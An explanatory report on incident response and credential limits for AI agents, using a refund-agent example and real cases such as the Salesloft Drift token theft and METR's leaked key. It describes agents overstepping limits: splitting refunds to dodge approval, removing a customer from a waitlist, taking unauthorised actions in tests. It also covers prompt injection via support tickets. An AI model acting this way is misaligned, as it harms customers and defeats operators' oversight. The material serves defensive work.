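# Incident response and credential boundaries for production AI systems

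## What an AI incident is and what a credential allows

A production AI system is an AI model, with its software and data connections, in live use by an organisation or its customers. A growing number of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by making tool calls. A tool call is a request to other software, for example to read a file or send an email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes agents, which plan and act without a person having to step in, from other generative AI, which makes content for people to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public code that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

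Definitions of an incident differ. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that involves an AI system and results in harm. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks law or security policy. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's general guide to incident response, uses this legal definition. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. An agent with access to money and customer records can fail in either way, and responders may not know at first which kind of failure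 they are dealing with.

Most of the damage in an AI incident happens through credentials. A credential is anything that proves the right to access a system, such as a password, key or token. An agent's credential boundary is the limit on what it can reach with the credentials it holds or can obtain. Incident response means preparing for incidents, stopping them and repairing the damage, and the amount of work depends heavily on how wide that boundary was when the incident happened.

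### One refund, step by step

Take an online shop whose customer-support agent reads tickets, looks up accounts and issues refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

The runtime, which is the software around the model, puts the ticket in the model's input, along with the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs text, in this case a structured request containing the name of the refund tool, a payment number and an amount of $40. The request has no effect until the runtime acts on it. The runtime finds the tool by its name, checks that the amount is a number and that the payment number has the right form, and runs the tool's code. That code attaches the shop's credential and sends the request to the payment company. The payment company checks the credential, moves the money and returns a confirmation. The runtime adds the confirmation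 to the model's input so that the agent can write back to the customer.

The credential in this case is a token, a digital credential for software. It has a scope, meaning the actions and data it permits, and usually an expiry time, after which it stops working. The shop can also revoke the token, which makes it invalid before it expires. On each request, the payment company checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, and that its scope covers refunds. If so, the refund goes through without any check on the kettle or the agent's reason for acting.

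Saltzer and Schroeder described this way of controlling access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket, "incontestable proof that the presenter is authorized" to reach the object it names. The ticket authorizes whoever presents it. A bearer token, the common kind of credential today, likewise works for anyone who has a copy.

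Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's request can involve as many as four parties: the model that chooses the action, the customer who asked for help, the runtime that holds the token, and the company that receives the request. The receiving company accepts a valid token, but the token doesn't establish whether the model's choice matched what the customer was entitled to ask for.

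By default, the runtime may not catch a bad request before it attaches the token. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what happens after a model produces a harmful call, using the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none of them, as shipped, checks the actual values in a call against a rule and blocks the call if it fails. In a test on a mock merchant account, LangChain's normal path executed a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add a check on the values themselves, and the audit did not cover whatever Stripe does on its own servers. But if the shop has added nothing, the only check left is the payment company's check of the token.

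### Four causes of one wrong refund

Suppose the shop's accountant finds a $900 refund that nobody should have received. The payment company's record shows a valid token and a permitted action. Four different events could have caused this refund.

An attacker may have steered the agent, even though the token never left the shop. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and a support ticket is an obvious place to put it, since anyone can write one. In a benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, the attack text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These were attempts in a sandbox, where no real money could move, but a shop with thousands of tickets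 a day would be tempted to use the cheaper models.

An attacker may instead have stolen the token, perhaps from a log file or a compromised tool, and used it from another machine. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists theft and steering as separate threats, and they require different first responses. Switching off the agent doesn't stop a thief, who can use the token without it, and replacing the token leaves a malicious ticket in the queue. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred low-effort methods, such as phishing and credential theft, to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. This is some reason to suspect theft early, but not a strong one here, because writing a malicious ticket in a few lines of plain English also takes little effort.

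The agent may have made a mistake without any attacker involved, by misreading $90.0 as $900 or matching the complaint to the wrong order.

Lastly, the agent may have exceeded its task without anyone prompting it to. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step that the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. This differs from an error because the agent reached its goal, but in a way the user had not approved. A support agent would be doing the same if it split a $900 refund into nine $100 refunds to avoid needing a manager's approval for a larger amount.

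Tests have produced more serious cases. In July 2026, agents under evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often products on sale fail.

US agencies call the serious form of this fourth cause a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their October 2026 guidance, which defines the term as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The agencies write "SI control incident" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*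 explains. Their definition excludes actions that result mainly from prompt injection, because an attacker did instruct them. So the shop cannot tell from the payment record whether it has had a control incident, and has to find out what was in the agent's input when the agent made the call.

### Least privilege

Responders have to tell these causes apart, but an organization can limit the damage from all of them in advance by applying least privilege, a principle that is half a century old. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a computer-security course, reproduces the journal page on which Saltzer and Schroeder explained it. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason, which does not mention attackers, was that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident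 or error". They added that when few programs hold a privilege, there are few to audit if someone misuses it, which helps anyone investigating an incident.

The shop could give its agent the token that the finance staff use, which can refund any payment, change the bank account that receives the shop's takings and export every transaction. If the payment company offers such limits, the shop could instead use a token that permits only refunds to the original card, up to $100 each and $2,000 a day. The two tokens differ in blast radius, meaning everything that could be read, changed or destroyed if one component were compromised. A fault that runs unnoticed for three days costs at most $6,000 in refunds with the narrow token, but with the broad one it could cost three days' takings and compromise every customer's privacy. An expiry time also limits the damage, because a thief can use a token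 that lapses after an hour for at most that hour, unless the thief can steal the next one as well.

The $6,000 ceiling does not depend on the cause, because the payment company applies the limit to each request. The requests look alike whether they come from a steered agent, a thief, an agent in error or an agent that has exceeded its task. Mellafe Zuvic makes a similar argument for a check inside the runtime, which would block a forbidden call whatever led the model to produce it. That check covers only three of the four causes, because a thief with the token can bypass the shop's runtime and send requests directly to the payment company. A limit that the receiving system enforces also applies to the thief's requests.

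An agent's credential boundary also includes any credentials it can find while working. If the support agent can open a shared folder where someone has left an administrator's password, that password is inside its boundary, whatever the agent's own token permits. According to National Law Review's summary of the US guidance, organisations should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

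Narrow access cannot prevent every incident. The support agent must be able to write to customers, so it can put one customer's home address into a reply to another without exceeding its permissions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that a monitor cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders if it checks permissions but ignores the content and quantity of the data sent.

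### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a program can do harm with permissions it holds for a good reason. In a story Hardy called nearly true, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

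According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who started it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Least privilege would have helped only partly. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output. Hardy's solution was to combine a file's name and the permission to use it in one object, called a capability. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics file. A customer without a capability for the billing file then cannot make the compiler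 write to it.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop's token opens every customer account, but the person who wrote the ticket is entitled to see only their own. If that person asks for the delivery address on someone else's order, the agent can look it up, and the account system will accept the token. This requires no hidden instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case in an office, where an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary and the agent's own permissions are enough to fetch it. Hardy's solution works quite well for lookups. If the runtime gives the agent a credential that opens only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, the agent can't look up the other order.

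Hardy's compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. This is harder with refunds, because a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as a single run of text. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, has a cure because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C argues that prompt injection may never have one, and that designers should reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

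The article recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the support agent from issuing refunds at all, since customers cannot refund themselves. The shop must therefore choose between sending every refund request to a person and leaving the agent some authority that an attacker could misuse through a hostile ticket. If it chooses the second, the $100 and $2,000 limits set how much money it has agreed to risk.

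### The stages of response

The shop also needs a plan for when something gets through. Official frameworks divide the work differently, but six stages recur. To prepare, the shop lists the agent's credentials, decides who may switch the agent off and rehearses doing it. To detect an incident, staff or monitoring software identify unusual activity, such as a run of refunds at exactly the limit, and work out whether it is harmful. To contain the incident, the shop stops further harm by pausing the agent, revoking its token or both. To remove the cause, it deletes the malicious ticket, closes the leak through which the token escaped or corrects the faulty instruction. To recover, it corrects its accounts and records and returns the agent to work. To learn from the incident, it changes the permissions, the monitoring or the plan. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as they emerge,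 since recovery now often takes weeks or months.

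## Adapting incident response plans to AI, 2024 to 2026

Security teams worked out these stages for ordinary computer systems, which don't choose their own actions. In 2024, governments and industry groups began extending them to AI. They started with the fairly narrow problem of what companies and governments would need to tell each other during an incident.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise in June 2024, in which participants talked through how they would respond to an invented AI incident at each turn. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency ran this exercise and a second with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. The aims were to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find weaknesses in their plans. In the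 second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook. The JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry, published the finished version in January 2025. The playbook covers how organisations collaborate. It could help an organisation decide what to share about a compromised agent, but the organisation would still need its own plan for stopping one.

In April 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished the third revision of SP 800-61, the general guide to incident response by Nelson and colleagues. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the guide's history back to 1991. Earlier versions helped organisations set up incident response as a new function, whereas revision 3 treats it as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. NIST (2025) said in its announcement that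 all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) play a role in response. The shop's $100 limit on refunds therefore becomes part of its incident plan, under "protect", even though the shop sets that limit long before an incident.

Revision 3 covers all cybersecurity incidents and does not treat AI separately. Nelson's slides describe the roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target, which fits a working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. It can also be a deceiver, used by an attacker to make phishing emails more convincing or by a defender to set a decoy. An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved fits neither role.

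### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

In October 2025, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, supplied much of the missing detail. The framework leaves general incident response to the NIST guide and concentrates on what differs when the system under attack contains an AI model.

The framework lists incident types differently for executives and responders. The executives' list has four groups: performance failures, attacks on the model and its training data, bias and other ethical failures, and misuse such as deepfakes. It doesn't include stolen credentials or harmful actions by agents. The responders' list has five groups, for incidents involving data, the model, its deployment, the infrastructure or how people use the system.

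Three of the four causes of the shop's wrong refund have a place on this second list. Prompt injection is a deployment incident. The use of a stolen token comes closest to "unauthorized access", an infrastructure incident. An agent that exceeds its task belongs under "rogue agentic AI", for which the coalition's example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user types a harmless "thanks". An agent might exceed its task by mistake or because an attacker planted an instruction earlier, so the label covers the behavior responders see, whatever its cause. A plain mistake over an amount has no entry. These gaps matter because the coalition expects responders to classify an incident from this list during triage, when they decide how serious it is and whom to call.

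Preparation begins with an inventory. The coalition says this inventory should cover every production model, with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. Elsewhere the coalition adds prompts, datasets, connectors to outside services and the system's other software dependencies. These lists leave out credentials, so an organization could follow them fully and still not know, during an incident, which tokens its agent holds, who issued them and what each one gives access to.

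The advice on monitoring is more useful for credential problems. The coalition lists twelve things to log, including the time, the identity of the user or machine that acted, the text the model received and produced, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and a session number that links the records. With these, the shop could distinguish between the possible causes of its $900 refund. If the payment company recorded a refund and the shop's log has no matching tool call, someone probably used the token from elsewhere. If there is a matching call, the text the model received just before it will usually show either a hostile instruction or an ordinary complaint. The shop has to save all this as it happens because, as the coalition points out, a model given the same input twice may not produce the same output, so responders can't count on recreating the event afterwards.

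Containment depends on how the organisation built its system. With a bare language model, responders can filter inputs and outputs, or lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. If the model has a memory, they can reset it. If it looks up documents before answering, they can quarantine the suspect source. For agents, the coalition recommends disabling tools, strengthening authorization and checking that agents have only the permissions they need. On any system, responders can also take blunter measures, such as slowing down requests, blocking a user or returning to an earlier version of the model.

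Disabling the refund tool would stop a hostile ticket from costing the shop any more money, and the agent could still answer questions about delivery dates. It would not stop a thief who has the token. The framework is inconsistent about when to deal with stolen credentials. A table arranged by the six NIST functions includes revoking leaked keys in the immediate response, but the executive summary leaves rotating keys and tokens until after containment, along with the repairs. A shop that followed the summary would give the thief more time to issue refunds.

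### Who decides

Someone needs the authority to take these steps at any hour. The Coalition for Secure AI uses a common scheme in which one role is accountable for each task and has the final say. Others do the work, give advice or are kept informed. The coalition tells organisations to adapt its example matrix, which follows.

| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Gives advice | Kept informed |
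|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | – | Legal, communications |
| Investigate the technical cause | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
| Communicate with outsiders | Legal | Communications | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the report afterwards | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal, communications | – |

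The incident commander, who runs the response, therefore decides whether to take a model offline, and an AI engineer carries it out. A shop that could lose money every minute during an incident would want to settle beforehand whether the commander may act before reaching a lawyer. It would also want to add a row to the matrix for revoking a credential, because the person who can cancel the refund token may well work in finance or IT and have nothing to do with the model.

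The coalition makes the model's provider responsible for the robustness of the model and the security of the machines that run it. The business that uses the model has to control what goes into it, filter what comes out and detect incidents. The shop therefore has to check for strange refunds itself rather than rely on the model's developer to notice them.

### What goes into a playbook

A playbook turns the general plan into instructions for one kind of incident. The coalition's template has six parts: a description of the incident type, ways to detect it, criteria for judging its severity, a checklist for containing it, technical steps for removing the cause and restoring service, and messages managers have approved in advance. The framework also includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, an OASIS format that lets software carry out some steps and lets organisations exchange playbooks.

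The sample response to prompt injection depends on where the hostile text came from. If a user typed it, the response is to suspend the session and ask a person to review it. If it arrived in a retrieved document, the response is to filter the document or rank it lower. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the response is to take the agent offline. Each response then calls for alerting the security team and recording the incident in a register. No step checks what the agent did with its access before anyone noticed the text. In the shop's case, the hostile ticket would be quarantined, but the attacker would keep the $900 until the accountant found out.

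The coalition advises teams to run a tabletop exercise every quarter, which is an easy way to find a missing step like this one.

### The Capital One breach and the credential-theft playbook

The coalition based its sample playbook for stolen credentials on a case that didn't involve AI. In March 2019 a former employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS) broke into the systems that the US bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. The bank had misconfigured a web application firewall, a program that screens traffic to a website. The intruder used it to make the bank's server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is an example of the confused deputy Hardy described, because the server used its position on the network to carry out an outsider's requests.

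One of those addresses belongs to the metadata service, where a machine in the cloud collects its own temporary credentials. The intruder obtained the firewall's credentials this way. These credentials gave access to far more than a firewall needs, including more than 700 storage areas, called buckets, with personal data on over 106 million people. The intruder copied about 30 gigabytes. Although the credentials were temporary, their scope was so wide that the intruder didn't need them for long.

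Capital One's logs recorded activity from the intrusion, but no alert followed, and the bank found out when an outsider reported it. The bank had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but, according to the coalition, had not enforced some of its controls, including those on access permissions, monitoring and logging.

The playbook starts with monitoring software that looks for suspicious use of the metadata service, followed by unusual listing of storage buckets. If the evidence points to an attack, the steps are as follows:

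1. Isolate the affected machine and revoke the credentials connected with the theft, whether temporary or long-lived.
2. Alert the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and give it the logs and the record of how the credentials were in use.
3. Review the permissions attached to the machine and remove any that are too broad, such as the right to perform every possible action on stored data.
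4. Work out from the storage logs how much data the attacker took, when and from where.
5. Notify regulators and affected customers.
6. Record the root cause, the gaps in detection and the changes to permissions and alerts.

The first step isolates the machine so that it can't leak new credentials, and revokes the old ones so that the attacker can't use them elsewhere. Both actions come before the slower work of finding out what the attacker took. The same sequence would work for the shop's agent with few changes. The shop would pause the agent and revoke its token, narrow the scope of the next token, and compare the payment company's records with its own log of tool calls.

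But the playbook lacks two parts of the coalition's own template: criteria for severity and a procedure for restoring service. As a result, it doesn't specify who issues new credentials or how they confirm that the original flaw is gone. If a team puts new credentials on a machine with the same flaw, the attacker can collect those too. Everything in the playbook also depends on an alert, which Capital One didn't have.

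### Japan's two measures

Japan's AI Safety Institute took a more abstract approach in January 2026 with AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System), a set of concepts for adding AI to an existing plan. The institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need to get better at noticing them and keeping them small. It proposes two measures of readiness. Observability is how well an organisation can follow the AI system's decisions, internal state and data in real time. Controllability is how well it can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires.

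An organisation can have observability without control, or the reverse. If the shop can see its agent issuing strange refunds but nobody on duty can revoke the token, it has observability but can't stop the refunds. If it can switch the agent off but has no record of what the agent read, it will probably switch off everything, including the parts that worked, because it can't tell which part failed. The institute calls this condition "limited observation" and warns that it leads to excessive countermeasures. A business with neither ability is in the most dangerous position, which the institute calls an "unmanaged situation".

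The two questions are a helpful addition to the coalition's long tables because a manager can ask both about any agent in a few minutes. The institute also explores whether AI could judge the scope of an incident and how to limit it. That is appealing when events move quickly, but the coalition had already cautioned that attackers can target the AI tools investigators use.

The institute observes that staff often first identify an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover only during analysis that the AI caused it. If so, they would not use a separate AI plan at the start, when it would be most useful. The institute therefore presents AI-IRS as an extension of existing plans, not a replacement.

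### The dispute over a new plan

Some disagreed that extending existing incident response guidance would be enough. NIST brought the two sides together at a workshop on 14 May 2026, organised in response to the federal AI Action Plan. In its opening slides, NIST asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents resulting from AI differ from other incidents.

NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) contains the speakers' own summaries of their positions. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, argued that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived, complex and often keeps no logs, and he offered a draft framework for investigating attacks on it. By contrast, Robert Saul of AWS argued that incident response for AI follows the same planning cycle with new assets, people and kinds of failure,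 and is "not a new discipline".

Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity held that both camps are wrong. On this view, the familiar life cycle still applies, but detection, containment, recovery and forensics each have one specific weakness, which agents worsen until the plan stops working.

The signals responders need to detect an incident are now in the model's reasoning. The valid token on the payment record does not show why the $900 refund was made. Containment has to restrict what the agent may do, whereas older plans cut off a section of the network. In recovery, the organisation must now produce evidence for those who oversee it, as well as correct the system. Forensics, the reconstruction of what happened, fails without what Lambros calls a "reproducibility envelope", captured before the incident. For the shop, this would presumably include the model's version, its instructions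 and settings, and the text it received.

The first two problems have precedents from before AI agents. Capital One's intruder also held valid credentials, and the storage system accepted them. The coalition's playbook for that case already calls for revoking credentials as well as isolating a machine, because cloud computing had made network boundaries a poor means of containment before agents arrived. The fourth problem is more plausibly new. Investigators of ordinary software can often reproduce a failure by running the program again with the same input, but they can't rely on this with a language model. The fix for this problem also belongs in preparation, because nobody can capture the envelope after the event.

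The two camps disagree less about attacks than their slogans suggest. Saul also wrote that each phase "requires rethinking", and Lambros kept all the phases. It is harder to decide what to do when there is no attacker. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% were unintentional. The incidents came from public media reports, which may miss attacks that companies kept quiet, and nearly all of them predate today's agents. Even so, a plan that begins by looking for intruders would have started in the wrong place for most of them. If the support agent misreads an amount, a security team may reasonably decide that the error isn't its problem. Someone has to add such events to the plan and specify who handles them, which a longer list of assets doesn't do.

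### NIST's conclusions and the two-part revision

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in November 2026. Its position is close to Lambros's. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST concludes that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI" and makes updating them a priority.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised actions. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services. The report therefore identifies credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions as areas that need more attention. Participants also wanted better control of non-human identities, which are accounts that belong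 to software. The report recommends that organisations keep detailed records of these identities and of their models, agents and data sources, which would fill the gap in the coalition's inventory.

The shop may also lack the evidence it needs, because its model provider, cloud provider or reseller may hold the technical records. That supplier may also be the only party able to fix the fault. Participants recommended contracts that specify what a supplier must preserve, when it must report an incident and what the customer may audit. They also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than people can respond. A plan that requires a meeting before anyone can revoke a token may therefore be too slow.

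NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Of the four causes of the wrong refund, the hostile ticket and the stolen token would fall under Part A, and the agent's mistake and its overreach would fall under Part B.

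This split answers the objection that cybersecurity plans ignore failures without an attacker. But when the shop finds the refund, it doesn't yet know the cause. If the two parts prescribe different first steps or put different people in charge, responders will have to choose between them before they have looked at the logs. It would be safer for both parts to start with pausing the agent, revoking the token and saving the records, and diverge only afterward.

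NIST also plans to examine its guidance on logging and information sharing, form a standing community of practitioners, and write separate principles for highly capable agents that exceed their tasks during training and testing. US agencies had already issued practices for such agents in October 2026, and National Law Review notes that these practices build on revision 3. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines.

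### Whether plans improve outcomes

The case for all these plans rests mainly on expert opinion. When NIST released revision 3, it predicted that the guidance "will help organizations reduce the number and impact of incidents". Japan's institute uses invented future scenarios to illustrate what it calls the anticipated effects of AI-IRS. CISA's account of its two exercises lists objectives but no measured results.

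Falowo and Bou Abdo, in *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, surveyed 194 professionals in the United States about automation in incident response and whether established frameworks are adequate for AI-driven threats. The survey mainly covers attackers' and defenders' use of AI, not a company's own agent going wrong. A survey of this kind can show whether practitioners trust their plans, but not whether those with a plan lost less.

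General cybersecurity offers something closer to a measured outcome. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA teams carried out on two critical infrastructure organisations at their request. At the first, the testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers had to continue as if they had already got in, and the defenders still intercepted some of what they did. CISA concluded that effective processes and communication matter for early detection. That seems plausible, but the two organisations may have differed in staff, budget and software as well as in their plans, and the tests did not cover AI systems.

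There is better reason to believe that a plan on paper does little by itself. Capital One is one example. In The Future Society's (2026) report on an expert roundtable about preventing serious AI incidents, one finding is headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". This is also opinion, though it comes from people with no obvious reason to belittle such plans.

Researchers would need better records to compare organisations that had rehearsed an incident response plan with those that hadn't. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University argued that existing records of AI incidents contain too little about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri proposed a federal database with mandatory disclosure. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging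 AI risks. If Congress passed the bill, the board might produce first-hand accounts.

The coalition recommends that organisations test their plans with technical drills, in which teams practise containment and measure their response times. For example, the shop could issue its agent a spare token, tell the team without warning that a thief has it, and time how long it takes until the payment company refuses a request that uses it.

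## Losses from over-broad and stolen credentials, 2025 to mid-2026

In August 2025 a thief used tokens from an AI chat service for at least ten days before anyone revoked them. In March 2026 someone stole a research group's AI key and used it for about three weeks. A month later a coding agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds, which left no time to revoke its access. The organisations involved have published accounts detailed enough to work out which credential was used to do the damage in each case and what narrower limit would have reduced it.

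### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. Many of these connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without knowing the user's password. After a customer approved the connection once, Drift held an access token, which it sent with each request, and a refresh token, which it used to get new access tokens. These tokens gave Drift standing access to records at hundreds of companies.

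According to the notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder used GitHub tokens to look for secrets and copied code from several projects, then got into the Drift chatbot's systems in Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the thief used these tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potential victims.

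The cause was a stolen credential, so removing the chat window from every customer's website would not have stopped the copying.

Cloudflare, a network and security company, was one of the victims and published a timeline accurate to the second (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days finding out what they contained. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

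The tickets contained more credentials, because customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste in a key or a log file. Larsen and colleagues judged that the thief mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Cloudflare searched its own stolen tickets and found 104 tokens it had issued to customers. It replaced them all between 26 and 29 August and found no suspicious activity, but by then the thief had held them for at least nine days. The blast radius of Drift's token therefore included whatever those 104 tokens could open, which nobody could have worked out from the scope of Drift's token alone.

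Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, without explaining how. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not mention that someone had already stolen tokens. It also assured customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that the issue did not affect them, but on 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

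Salesloft and its partners could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived credentials that a customer creates and pastes in. Salesloft could not cancel these, so each customer had to find its keys and revoke them at each service. Salesloft was still urging customers to do so when it took Drift offline on 5 September. It brought the chatbot back on 16 September and restored the remaining connections gradually.

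The thief also tried a stolen token on Okta, and the failure is unusually good evidence about which limit would have helped other companies. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept requests only from approved network addresses. Its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Okta's controls also protected it that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from another software supplier, Gainsight. Okta sells identity products, but the setting that blocked the thief is part of Salesforce, and Salesloft and Gainsight had both published the addresses their software used.

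Okta's security chief told CyberScoop about the blocked attempts. According to CyberScoop, many companies had no such address restriction because someone has to set it up by hand, with information from every supplier. The restriction also fails against a thief who works from an approved address. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a later campaign in which the attacker ran tools inside a victim's own cloud systems, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. The Drift thief had been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to do the same. A narrower scope would have helped wherever the requests came from. If Drift did not need to read Cloudflare's existing support tickets, a token without that permission would have kept the 104 customer tokens out of the thief's reach.

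### METR's model key

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sometimes before their release. In March 2026 it lost an API key for running publicly available AI models on its account. The key gave no access to customer records.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine and had put their dashboard on the internet behind a Google login. The dashboard's code, much of it written by an AI, had a fault that silently disabled the login, so anyone could use the dashboard for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its key, which the agent supplied, and also set up a separate way back into the machine.

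Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits that would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

The attacker briefly steered METR's agent to get the key, but the loss came from the stolen credential, and the attacker no longer needed the agent after the theft. No one had compromised the model that the key gave access to, and it answered the attacker's requests as it would have answered any customer's.

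METR's staff did not at first recognise the theft, even at roughly $29,000 a day. They were used to evaluations that consume huge amounts of model time, and to odd error messages, which are common when testing unreleased models. Not all staff could see on the internal usage dashboard when the developer was refusing requests for exceeding a rate limit. The credits were also free, so there was no budget to run out. Staff eventually realised that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation.

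METR then traced the usage to the researcher's machine. It cut off all of the researcher's access, shut the machine down, kept a copy of its disk for the investigation and replaced every credential on it. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company. Going well beyond revoking the one key was sensible because the attacker could get into the whole machine. METR's security consultants, Calif, checked its findings, and the investigation found no compromise beyond the single key.

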